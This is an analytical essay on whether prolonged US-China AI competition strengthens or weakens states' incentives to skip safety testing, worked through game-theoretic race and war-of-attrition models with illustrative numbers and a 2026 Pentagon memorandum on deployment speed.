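# Long AI competition between states and the incentive to cut safety corners

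## Long contests, short races and what it means to cut a safety corner

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI) for commercial advantage and military power, and they may go on competing for decades without either winning outright. Throughout, each government has to decide how long to test an AI system before using it, and the delay is a greater disadvantage when a rival is building too. Some analysts think a long contest leaves a state room to be careful, while others think it makes the state less careful over time. The disagreement is still open partly because the formal study of AI races began with a model that did not include duration.

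A state *cuts a safety corner* when it deploys a system with less testing or protection than it would choose if it had no rival. The definition counts only the reduction caused by rivalry, so a government that tests little because it is short of money, or because the system is harmless, is not cutting a corner. When a state does have a rival, the level it would have chosen without one can't be observed.

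The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum on AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In it, the Secretary of War ordered that the newest commercial models reach military users within 30 days of their public release. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and told the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend). Suppose the department would spend 90 days on a new model if no other military were adopting AI. The safety corner it cuts is then the missing 60 days. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can observe how long the department would take without the race. The memorandum is still better evidence than most, since the Secretary gave the race as his reason. But it is an order and doesn't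 record which tests anyone dropped, and some of its hurry comes from impatience with bureaucracy.

A model can compare how fast companies develop AI when they race with how fast they would under a common rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulated three competing AI companies passing through a period in which AI speeds up AI research. They take 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule that serves their joint interest. Gan assumed the 18 months based on a published scenario, and the companies cut safety corners only by developing faster while their safety effort stays fixed. The 51-month gap therefore illustrates the definition of cutting a safety corner and isn't an estimate.

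### Three kinds of contest

People say "race" for several different contests, and the differences matter for what a skipped test can buy.

In a *race to a finish line*, the first side to reach a certain level of capability gains a lasting, decisive advantage. The usual candidate for that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) attributes this view to national security circles in the United States, which expect a sprint that ends within a few years. The paper favors comparing the contest to a marathon, in which countries compete over how widely they put AI to use. In a sprint, skipping a test saves time that could decide who wins.

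In a *preemption race*, the side that acts first wins, so each side is tempted to act early. A state may already have a system it could deploy, and must decide whether to use it now or improve it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states choosing when to deploy AGI. The chance that the system is safe rises quickly with research time at first, then more and more slowly, approaching certainty but never reaching it. Waiting therefore makes the system more likely to be safe, but also gives the rival more time to deploy first.

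A *war of attrition* reverses the effect of waiting, because each side spends resources to stay in and the side that holds out longer takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace the standard version to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who published it in 1974. Two states that keep paying for enormous data centres, each hoping the cost will make the other quit first, are in a similar position. It is much less clear what they gain by skipping a safety test. Skipping it might bring in some income sooner, or it might cause an accident that ends the contest for both.

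A rivalry can combine a long contest with short races. Two states may spend thirty years trying to outlast each other, yet during a crisis each may want to be the first to switch on a particular system.

### A race without a clock

Most later work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

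A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how bad the team thinks it would be for a rival to win. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of e = 0.4, which means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

The model predicts what the teams do by finding an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no side gains by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched would end up alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, because it only has to be stable.

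Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the trim brings a gain of εse/µ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster, a loss of ε/n. The team stops trimming where gain and loss are equal:

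s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and they care only half as much about losing (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero. In the first example, if both teams can see each other's capability, the average risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows.

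That formula doesn't include any length of time. The "fastest" team is just the one with the highest score. Teams all choose once, at the same time, so none can run out of money or slow down after seeing a rival slow down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call it a static race. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic version in a footnote as a possible refinement. They also remark that a race that takes some time would have a "ratchet effect", with each team cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. In that remark, teams reach the equilibrium over time, but the length of the race doesn't affect where the equilibrium lies.

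One could represent a contest's length indirectly, through the model's other quantities. If a long contest embitters the two sides and raises e from 0.5 to 1, the two-team risk rises from zero to 50 percent. If it instead makes skill count for more and shortcuts for less, raising µ from 1 to 2, the risk at e = 1 falls from 50 percent to zero. Both effects are plausible, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

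The omission is still common. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues modelled a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing becomes rational if a state considers the harm from losing control of the technology large enough. For two equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state will pause if its rival does when it rates that harm above about 1.6 times the value of winning. To pause while its rival races, it would have to rate the harm at nearly nine times the value of winning. Between the two figures, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause.

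That result counts against the common claim that a pause can never be in a state's interest. But the states again choose only once, which the paper lists first among its limitations. The paper speculates that if the model included time, a state would pause until a little more safety was worth less than getting in ahead of its rival. The one-shot model can't show when that would happen or whether a longer contest would delay it.

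### Why a long contest might ease the pressure

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition offers "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead", because rivals copy what the leader does. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its own four months later. If a lead lasts months and the contest lasts decades, a competitor loses very little by spending a few months on testing.

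A *discount rate* measures how fast the value of a payoff falls the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, a benefit worth 100 today is worth about 74 if it arrives in ten years; at 10 percent it is worth about 39. A *patient* state is one with a low rate. For a state at 3 percent, getting the same lasting benefit six months sooner raises its value by about 1.5 percent, and it would be odd to run a serious risk of disaster for that. But this assumes that the state still gets the same benefit if it arrives late. If arriving six months late means getting nothing, the state loses the whole prize, and a low discount rate does not reduce that loss.

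The easing view has some formal support. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts with a one-shot game between two countries, then extends it to many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and play ends. The game lasts two rounds on average if that chance is 50 percent, and twenty if it is 5 percent. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when the chance is low, because the returns that countries earn before AGI arrives then matter more. This holds only if steady development brings higher returns in that period than accelerated development does. If accelerated development brings higher returns instead, a long wait undermines restraint in the version of the game where each country commits to a fixed plan.

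### Why it might add to the pressure

On the opposite view, a state that pays every year to stay in the contest wants something back, and deploying a system earlier is one way to get it. Years of rivalry can also change how the two sides see each other, gradually raising what the 2013 model calls enmity. Arbel and Tokson themselves describe a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to the other, and argue that each round of investment becomes further proof that the contest is real.

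In its memorandum, the Department of War says military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Arbel and Tokson draw the opposite conclusion from a similar expectation. The Department gives little explanation for its inference. The closest it comes is the Secretary's instruction to treat the speed of learning and updating as decisive, which makes sense if small gains in speed compound, so that the faster side pulls further ahead the longer the contest runs.

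*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of separate essays in which Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks a long, murky period before AGI is dangerous because states will misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She would prefer faster development that rivals can observe. Her worry is mainly about crises, so it bears only indirectly on untested systems. Brundage thinks the speed is the danger. He points out that AI companies now report external testing periods of days to weeks, where two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months, though he grants that more mature testing procedures explain part of the change. This is decent evidence that competition shortens testing, but his essay doesn't settle whether a *long* competition shortens it more.

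### Expectation and exposure

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the contest's expected length with its actual length. A state decides how much to test based on how long it expects the contest to last, but the danger it faces depends on how long the contest actually lasts. Brundage expects computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If a government believed Brundage but Kreps was right, it could spend its early years testing as little as it would in a short race, even though the contest would continue for decades.

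Pressure at a given date is also different from total risk over the contest. The link between them is the *disaster hazard*, the chance per unit of time of an accident or loss of control, given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. So a long contest can ease the pressure to cut corners and still be more dangerous overall. Two years at 2 percent a month give a 38 percent chance of disaster, while ten years at 0.5 percent a month give 45 percent.

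Whether a longer contest is safer also depends on whether the hazard comes from time or from gains in capability. Gan separates *state hazard*, which builds up for every month that a system of a given capability is in use, from *step hazard*, which comes with each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Safety research lowers both as it accumulates. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent on the slow, 69-month path and 75 percent in the 18-month race, because the slow path gives safety research more time to accumulate. If there is no step hazard, the state hazard is constant and safety effort is unchanged, the result reverses, because slower development only adds months of exposure. Gan also stops counting when the period of rapid progress ends, so neither figure includes risk from the decades of rivalry that might follow.

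## The war of attrition and the decision to test

The war of attrition is the simplest model of rivalry that predicts how long a contest will last. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) introduced it to explain how animals settle disputes by display, without touching each other.

Suppose two states compete until one gives up, and the other wins. Let c be what each sacrifices per year to stay in the contest, and let V be the prize, meaning the difference between winning and losing. In Maynard Smith's example, two birds compete for a territory and the loser nests somewhere worse, so the prize is only the gap between the two sites. Enmity enters this model through V, because a state that expects little from its own victory can still have a large V if it dreads its rival's.

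No quitting date shared by both states is stable. If V = 100 and c = 5, and both states plan to quit after eight years, either could do better by holding out one day longer, which would win the whole prize for almost no extra money. Both therefore have a reason to plan a later date. Once that date passes ten years, though, each state is spending more than 50 for an even chance of 100, and would do better to quit on the first day.

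Maynard Smith showed that random quitting is stable. Each side has a constant *concession rate*, the chance per year that it gives up, given that it is still in. Staying a little longer costs a state c per unit of time, and brings it V multiplied by its rival's concession rate. If the cost were higher than that, the state would leave at once, and if it were lower, the state would never leave. It is willing to do either only when the two are equal, so each side's concession rate must be

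c/V.

Either state can quit, so the contest ends at a rate of 2c/V and lasts V/2c years on average. In the example, each state has a 5 percent chance per year of giving up, and the mean length is 10 years. The chance that the contest lasts more than 20 years is e⁻², or 13.5 percent. On average, each state spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is zero and the two states together spend as much as the prize is worth.

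Because the rate is constant, a contest that has run for ten years will last another ten on average. Governments don't decide at random when to quit strategic programmes, but their decisions may look random to a rival that can't foresee their elections and budget crises. Maynard Smith's evidence was a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied widely in length, and eventual losers behaved much like winners until close to the end. These findings fit the model, but fights between fish are very different from competition between states.

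He also argued that a contestant gains nothing by revealing how long it will continue. If announcements alone could settle the contest, every contestant would announce that it would go on forever. A government's statement that it is ready for decades of competition is therefore weak evidence that it will compete that long.

The model has other equilibria, in which one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit. Bishop and Cannings generalized the game in 1978 but kept the two sides identical. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988), Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson allowed the sides to differ and found all the equilibria, including those with immediate surrender. Immediate surrender wastes nothing because there is no fight. Even an irrelevant difference can decide who surrenders. In Maynard Smith's example, the animal that arrived later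 always retreats, and this is stable even though arriving first doesn't make an animal stronger.

### Why the weaker side seems to win

Suppose the second state's cost rises to 10 a year while the first's stays at 5. The second state will stay only if the first concedes at a rate of 10/100, or 10 percent a year. The first will stay if the second concedes at 5 percent a year. So the state with the lower costs gives up twice as fast and loses two out of three contests.

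Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, gets the same two-thirds from an example in which the sides value the prize at 5 and 10, and calls the result odd. It arises because each side must concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between staying and leaving. A state with high costs will stay only if its rival is more likely to quit soon, so in equilibrium the rival concedes at a higher rate. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, considers this prediction implausible. It would be unwise to infer from it that expensive AI programmes win long contests. Economists have mostly responded by changing the model's assumptions about what each side knows about the other.

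### Not knowing the rival's costs

*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each know their own cost of staying in a market but not the other's. Firms with high costs leave sooner, so the longer a rival stays, the lower a firm expects that rival's costs to be.

Levin's version, in which each state privately knows how much it values the prize, is easier to illustrate with numbers. Private costs work in much the same way, because only the ratio of value to cost matters. Suppose each state's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, and staying in costs each state 5 a year. In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, a state that values the prize at 50 quits after a year and a half, one that values it at 100 quits after 7.7 years, and one that values it at 150 quits after about 25 years. The state that values the prize more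 always wins, so the odd result disappears.

The contest now lasts 6.7 years on average. But if neither state has quit after 7.7 years, both must value the prize at more than 100, and the contest can be expected to last another 13.3 years. The longer such a contest has lasted, the longer each side should expect it to continue, whereas in Maynard Smith's model the expected remaining time stays constant.

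Private information doesn't remove the other equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that there is generally a range of equilibria in which one side is more aggressive than the other, even if the only visible difference between them has no effect on costs or prizes. Fudenberg and Tirole get a single equilibrium by allowing for the possibility that a firm's costs are so low that it would stay forever whatever its rival did. That possibility is easy to imagine for AI, because a state whose AI industry pays for itself gains nothing by leaving. If both states are in that position, neither concedes and the contest never ends.

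### A small chance of a stubborn opponent

Levin also considers an opponent that might be stubborn, meaning that it would never quit. In the example of two states that lose 5 and 10 a year while competing for a prize of 100, suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. Every year without a concession makes each state more confident that the other is stubborn, and a state that isn't stubborn has no reason to stay once it is certain that the other is.

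Levin shows that both sides must reach that certainty at the same moment. If the low-cost state concedes at a rate of 10 percent a year, its rival becomes certain that it is stubborn after 46 years. If the high-cost state concedes at 5 percent a year, this takes 92 years. The dates can match only if the high-cost state is likely to quit on the first day, and with these numbers the chance is 90 percent. If it stays, its rival's estimate of the chance that it is stubborn jumps from 1 to 10 percent, and the contest continues.

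A tiny doubt about the opponent reverses the odd result, and the weaker side now usually gives up immediately. Even when the two sides' costs are close, at 5.5 a year against 5, the weaker side quits on the first day about a third of the time. *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* (Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson) found that such doubt can also make the more impatient side concede at once, though the result depends on which stubborn strategy is assumed. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) explains why the doubt has so much effect. Without it, a state can plan to hold out forever without losing anything, because it expects its rival to quit first. If the rival might be stubborn, the state might have to carry out the plan and bear the losses.

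*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) extends the argument to the case where neither side knows how much the other values the prize. The side perceived as weaker almost always leaves at the start, even if it wants the prize more. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) adds that uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger, which would give a government some reason to obscure its AI spending and resolve.

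Myatt says that the model alone can't account for delay, so if he is right, long wars of attrition need a special explanation. In his 2005 paper, fighting is still possible when the sides are nearly equal, or when stubbornness is more than a remote possibility. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) found that adding stubborn types narrows the equilibria to one only if there is a ceiling on how much a side could value the prize; otherwise, many remain. Such a ceiling may not exist when a government thinks its rival's victory would threaten its survival.

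Gieczewski's model may be the best explanation for a long contest between states. In it, both sides can see the costs of fighting, but those costs shift unpredictably over time, and a change that helps one side hurts the other. In the only equilibrium, both sides keep fighting while conditions stay within a middle range, and the disadvantaged side surrenders when conditions leave that range. Each side stays because conditions may turn in its favour. The supply of advanced chips and the public's tolerance for data centres could both shift unpredictably in ways that help one state and hurt the other, though many changes, such as a fall in the price of electricity, would help both.

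Fudenberg and Koh show that the same logic can govern which of two AI developers slows down first. It can also govern how long two sides hold out in a negotiation.

### Adding a decision about testing

None of these papers on attrition includes a decision about testing. The illustrative calculation below adds one, using invented numbers on the same scale as the prize of 100.

In the first case, testing is a running cost. A state deploys AI systems with a disaster hazard of 2 percent a year. A testing programme would cost 1 a year and lower the hazard to 1 percent. The loss that the state itself would bear in a disaster, L, is 200, twice the value of winning. The programme therefore avoids an expected loss of 2 a year (1 percent of 200) at a cost of 1. This is true every year, so the programme is worthwhile whether the contest lasts two years or twenty.

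L leaves out harm to everyone except the state. Gan calls the resulting part of the racing incentive the hazard externality, and separates it from the parts due to discounting and to the contest itself. If a disaster would do 200 in damage but only 50 would fall on the state, the programme saves the state 0.5 a year, which is less than its yearly cost of 1. A longer contest doesn't make the programme worthwhile, because each extra year adds the same shortfall of 0.5.

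Despite its cost, testing makes a state harder to outlast if it reduces expected accident losses by more than it costs and the state counts those losses among its own costs. Without testing, staying in costs 5 plus an expected accident loss of 4, or 9 a year. With testing, it costs 5 + 1 + 2, or 8 a year, including the testing and the remaining expected accident loss.

Testing can also be an up-front cost. A state might build a test range or train a corps of evaluators before it deploys anything. Call this cost K, and suppose it lowers the disaster hazard by D for as long as the contest lasts. The state saves D × L per year, but a saving in a later year counts for less, because the state discounts the future at a rate r, and because the contest may already be over. Let q be the chance per year that the contest ends and the risk ends with it, so that the expected length is 1/q. Adding up the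 savings over all future years gives a simple rule. Testing pays when

D × L/(r + q) > K.

With D = 1 percent, L = 200 and r = 5 percent, the saving is 2 a year. If K = 10, the results are:

| Expected length | q | Value of testing | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 3.6 | no |
| 5 years | 20% | 8.0 | no |
| 10 years | 10% | 13.3 | yes |
| 20 years | 5% | 20.0 | yes |
| No end | 0% | 40.0 | yes |

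The break-even length is just under seven years. A state that expects a shorter contest skips the test because it doesn't expect to use the result for long enough to justify it. This is the clearest argument that a long contest makes a state more careful, but it requires the state to have some patience. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the test is worth only 10 even if the contest never ends.

The ten-year row describes the original war of attrition, with V = 100 and c = 5. If both states' running costs double to 10 a year, the contest's expected length falls to five years, and the test is no longer worthwhile. Higher running costs could therefore reduce testing even if neither state is short of money, because both expect the contest to end sooner. In the version with private valuations, the expected time remaining grows as the contest goes on, so with the numbers used earlier, a state would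 reject the test at the start but accept it in the eighth year.

### When testing costs the lead

The example so far counts only the money spent on testing, but testing also takes time, and Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability. Suppose the delay lowers the state's chance of winning the prize of 100. In a 20-year contest, the test is worth 20 and costs 10, so it is still worthwhile if the delay lowers that chance by less than 10 percentage points. In a 10-year contest, the limit is only 3.3 points.

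In a pure war of attrition, the delay from testing wouldn't lower a state's chance of winning, because being ahead doesn't matter. In a race to a finish line, the same delay could make the state lose the whole prize. A real contest may be somewhere in between, for example if income from deployed systems pays for staying in it.

The delay might also leave a state permanently behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure by this measure, and the paper concludes that competition drives safety work down to the lowest workable level. But the measure leaves out the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so the conclusion largely follows from how the paper defines security.

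Putting the disaster back in gives a less extreme answer. If the state loses 1 a year from lagging behind for as long as the contest lasts, the net saving from testing falls from 2 a year to 1. In a 20-year contest, the benefit of the test then exactly offsets the loss of 10 from running it. If the state loses 2 a year or more from lagging, the test isn't worthwhile however long the contest lasts, because each additional year adds at least as much harm as benefit. Whether a long contest encourages testing therefore depends partly on whether a state that stops to test can catch up again.

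### When the money runs out

A state with a limited budget is like a side in Levin's analysis that everyone knows will run out of resources on a certain date. That side is bound to lose if it is still fighting then, so it would do better to quit at the start and save its money.

Suppose one state has 50 to spend, enough for ten years at 5 a year, and its rival has 45, enough for nine. If both know this, the rival gives up immediately. Now suppose the first state spends 10 on testing before the contest begins. It has 40 left, enough for only eight years, so the rival can outlast it and take the prize. The result is the same if testing instead raises the first state's yearly spending from 5 to 6, because its 50 then lasts only 8.3 years. Testing still saves more than it costs on average by preventing accidents, but preventing an accident doesn't add money to the budget.

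Budgets are often secret, which changes who quits and when. In *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, the side with fewer resources fights on until they are gone, rather than giving up at the start, to build a reputation for having plenty. A state bluffing in this way would have reason to keep up the spending its rival can see, such as new data centres, and cut spending its rival can't see. Internal testing is an obvious place to cut, though the model doesn't include it.

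In *Wars of Attrition with Endogenously Determined Budget Constraints*, Foster (2018) has each side choose its budget before the contest and finds that both plan to spend all of it. This suggests that funding for testing is better protected if a government sets it aside separately before the contest starts.

This may rarely apply to great powers. Hwang and Koh's *Wars of attrition with spending constraints* finds that the equilibrium depends on whether each side's spending limit binds. The United States and China can both tax and borrow, and neither is likely to drop out of AI because it spent too much on testing. The companies that build the systems are more exposed to spending limits, since investors can stop funding them.

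### When the risk and the contest end at different times

The rule for up-front testing rests on the strong assumption that the risk ends when the contest does. If a state puts an untested system in charge of part of its power grid and its rival then gives up, the system is still just as dangerous.

If all the risk outlives the contest, testing saves the state 2 a year permanently and is worth 40, however short the contest is. It is worth the same to a state with no rival. If half the risk remains, testing is worth about 22 in a two-year contest, compared with 3.6 when none remains. A short contest is a good reason to skip the test only if the state expects to withdraw the system or make it safe once the contest ends. Governments may well tell themselves they will do this, but by then other parts of the state may depend on the system.

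A test of one model is useful only while that model is in service, and that model may be replaced long before the contest ends. If models last a year on average, the state must add 100 percent a year to r + q. Testing is then worth 1.3 in a 2-year contest and 1.8 in a 20-year one. Both values are well below its cost of 10, so the length of the contest hardly matters. A military that adopts new models as fast as the US Department of War has ordered would get little lasting value from testing any one of them at length.

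Test ranges, trained evaluators and methods that carry over from one model to the next keep their value for many years. A state that expects decades of competition therefore has good reason to build up its ability to test, but it won't necessarily spend longer testing each system.

### More careful and still less safe

A longer contest also means more years of exposure to disaster, which can outweigh the benefit of extra testing. A hazard of 2 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over 5 years, while a hazard of 0.5 percent a year gives a 13.9 percent chance over 30 years. The longer contest has the lower total risk only if it lasts less than 20 years.

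The testing example gives a wider gap. A state that expects a two-year contest skips the test, so its hazard stays at 2 percent a year and its chance of disaster by the end is 3.9 percent. If it expects the contest to last twenty years, it runs the test and halves its hazard to 1 percent a year, but its chance of disaster by the end is 18 percent.

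## How the distance to the finish line changes behaviour

In a race to a finish line, a state can lose the prize by spending time on testing, so it ought to matter whether the line is two years away or thirty. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this most directly. Its model has a winner-take-all prize, like the 2013 Oxford model, but adds distance by requiring a developer to complete W rounds of work to win.

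### The rules of the race

Two developers, which can be companies or countries, race for supremacy in a field of AI. The finish line is W steps away. In each round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. Products already on the market also bring in a benefit b each round, which the two developers divide in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize B, and if they finish together they split it.

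A developer that works unsafely faces two risks. In any round, its unsafe methods come to light with probability p_fo, and it then earns nothing for that round. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability p_r if it is unsafe throughout and half of p_r if it is unsafe half the time. In the main version of the model, a setback doesn't hurt the rival.

Each developer follows one of three strategies. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means starting safe and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues don't assume that developers calculate which of these is best. They take a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average earnings per round with another's and may take over the other's strategy. It does so with probability

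1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other one earns, and β is how strongly developers respond to the difference. At β = 0.1, the value behind the paper's main results, a developer copies an equally successful one 50 percent of the time, and one that earns 10 more per round 73 percent of the time. Once in a while, a developer also tries a strategy at random. One strategy *prevails* over another if a lone newcomer using it is more likely to take over the population than a lone newcomer using the other would be in the reverse case.

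### A near prize and a far one

In the paper's main example, s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, p_r = 0.6, p_fo = 0.1 and B = 10,000.

When W is small, the prize per round is so large that income from existing products hardly matters. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each gets 0.5 B/W per round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 follow-up, covers the case of an unsafe developer racing a safe one. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, so it gets sB/W per round, which is 1.5 B/W here.

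A developer that works unsafely avoids a setback only 40 percent of the time, so it gets 0.6 B/W on average. That is more than 0.5 B/W, so other developers copy it and unsafe work spreads.

Being unsafe gives a developer less of an advantage when its rival is unsafe too, because the two have to share the prize. Each gets only 0.3 B/W, less than if both had been safe. But neither gains if it alone switches back to being safe, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one gets no part of the prize.

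When W is very large, the prize adds almost nothing per round, so the developers' choice depends on income from existing products. Two safe developers each earn half of 4, minus the safety cost of 1, which leaves 1 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes 60 percent of the market, or 2.4, but the chance of getting caught reduces this to 2.16, and the chance of a setback reduces it further to 0.864. This is less than the 1 it would earn by working safely, so neither developer gains by switching to unsafe work.

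Average earnings per round, including both the prize and the income from products, work out as follows:

| Rounds to the prize (W) | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Each of two unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 0.84 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The result doesn't depend on imitation in a population of 100, so it also holds for two governments. If two states choose between always safe and always unsafe, then at 100 rounds unsafe work is better for each state whatever its rival does, and at a million rounds safe work is. At 10,000 rounds, each state does best by matching the other, so mutual safety and mutual corner-cutting are both equilibria. Safe work becomes the better response to a safe rival at about 7,400 rounds, and to an unsafe rival only at about 62,500.

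The incentive to be unsafe when the prize is near is also much stronger than the incentive to be safe when it is distant. At 100 rounds, an unsafe developer earns about 10 more per round than the safe developers it races. At a million rounds, it earns only 0.13 less per round, and at β = 0.1 it would copy a safe developer barely more than half the time.

### How far away is far?

A round has no fixed length in the model. The outcome depends on how the prize divided by the number of rounds (B/W) compares with b. With the example's other values, an unsafe developer stops beating a safe rival once B/W falls below 1.36, about a third of b.

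If a round is a year, a 30-year contest counts as long only if the final prize is worth less than about ten years of the two states' combined income from AI. For a 10-year contest, the limit is about three and a half years of that income. A government might value the prize that modestly if it sees AI leadership as a large and profitable industry, but not if it expects the winner to dominate the world. In that case, or when enmity is high, even a 30-year race counts as short.

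The example also depends on counting the prize per round. An unsafe developer that wins in 67 rounds instead of 100 is credited with 50 percent more per round for the same prize. This way of counting suits a company that can start another race straight away, but it suits a patient state much less, since supremacy is worth nearly as much to it a little later. If only the total counts, the unsafe developer has a 40 percent chance of the whole prize, while a safe one is certain of half. A developer with a safe rival then does better by staying safe, even when the prize is near. A distant prize still favours safety more than a near one does. Assuming that income stops when the race does, exploiting a safe rival is worthwhile if the setback risk is below 50 percent when the prize is near, but only if it is below about 31 percent when the prize is far.

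Developers in the model choose one strategy for the whole race, so they can't become less careful near the end. If they could choose again, two developers that were safe 10,000 rounds from the prize would reach a point, with perhaps 5,000 left, where each would gain by cutting corners while its rival stayed safe. The risk of losing their earnings in a setback might deter them for a while, but a distant finish line would then delay corner-cutting more than prevent it.

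*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) restates the model so that the expected finish never gets closer. After each round, there is a fixed chance ω that the race needs another one, so the average length is 1/(1 − ω) rounds. If ω is 99 percent, the race lasts 100 rounds on average; if it is 99.99 percent, it lasts 10,000. Developers therefore have no reason to change their behaviour as time passes. Which version of the model fits AI depends on whether governments would know when the finish is near.

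### The thresholds near the prize

When the prize is near, only the speed gain and the setback risk matter. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore better for the pair when

p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33 percent at s = 1.5.

Safety needs a much higher risk to prevail. Imagine a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is safe, it gets half the prize from the safe rival and nothing from the unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize from the safe rival and half from the unsafe one, three times as much before counting speed and setbacks. Safety prevails only when

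p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78 percent.

When the risk from unsafe work is between 33 and 78 percent, all developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but unsafe work still becomes the norm. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and favour regulation there. At higher risks, developers choose safety without any rule. At lower risks, they earn more by working unsafely, and Han and colleagues count a rule that stops them as a loss.

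Reducing the speed gain from unsafe work has a limited effect. If unsafe work is only 10 percent faster, two developers are better off both working safely once the risk reaches 9 percent, but safety doesn't prevail until the risk reaches 70 percent, because even a small lead wins the entire prize. Adding competitors raises the risk at which safety prevails, from 78 percent with two developers to 94 percent with five, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

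Retaliation and inspection don't move either threshold. A conditionally safe developer responds only in the second round, when its unsafe rival is ahead and will stay there. A developer caught by an inspection loses one round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, in which a developer that gets caught loses its income for many later rounds, but this made no difference when the prize was close. To change behaviour at that point, an inspector would have to slow the developer down or deny it the prize.

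### Should anyone encourage risk when the prize is far?

When the prize is far off, inspection matters a great deal, and speed does not affect the comparison between all-safe and all-unsafe development. Han and colleagues reach their most surprising conclusion for this case, which is that policy should sometimes encourage developers to take risks.

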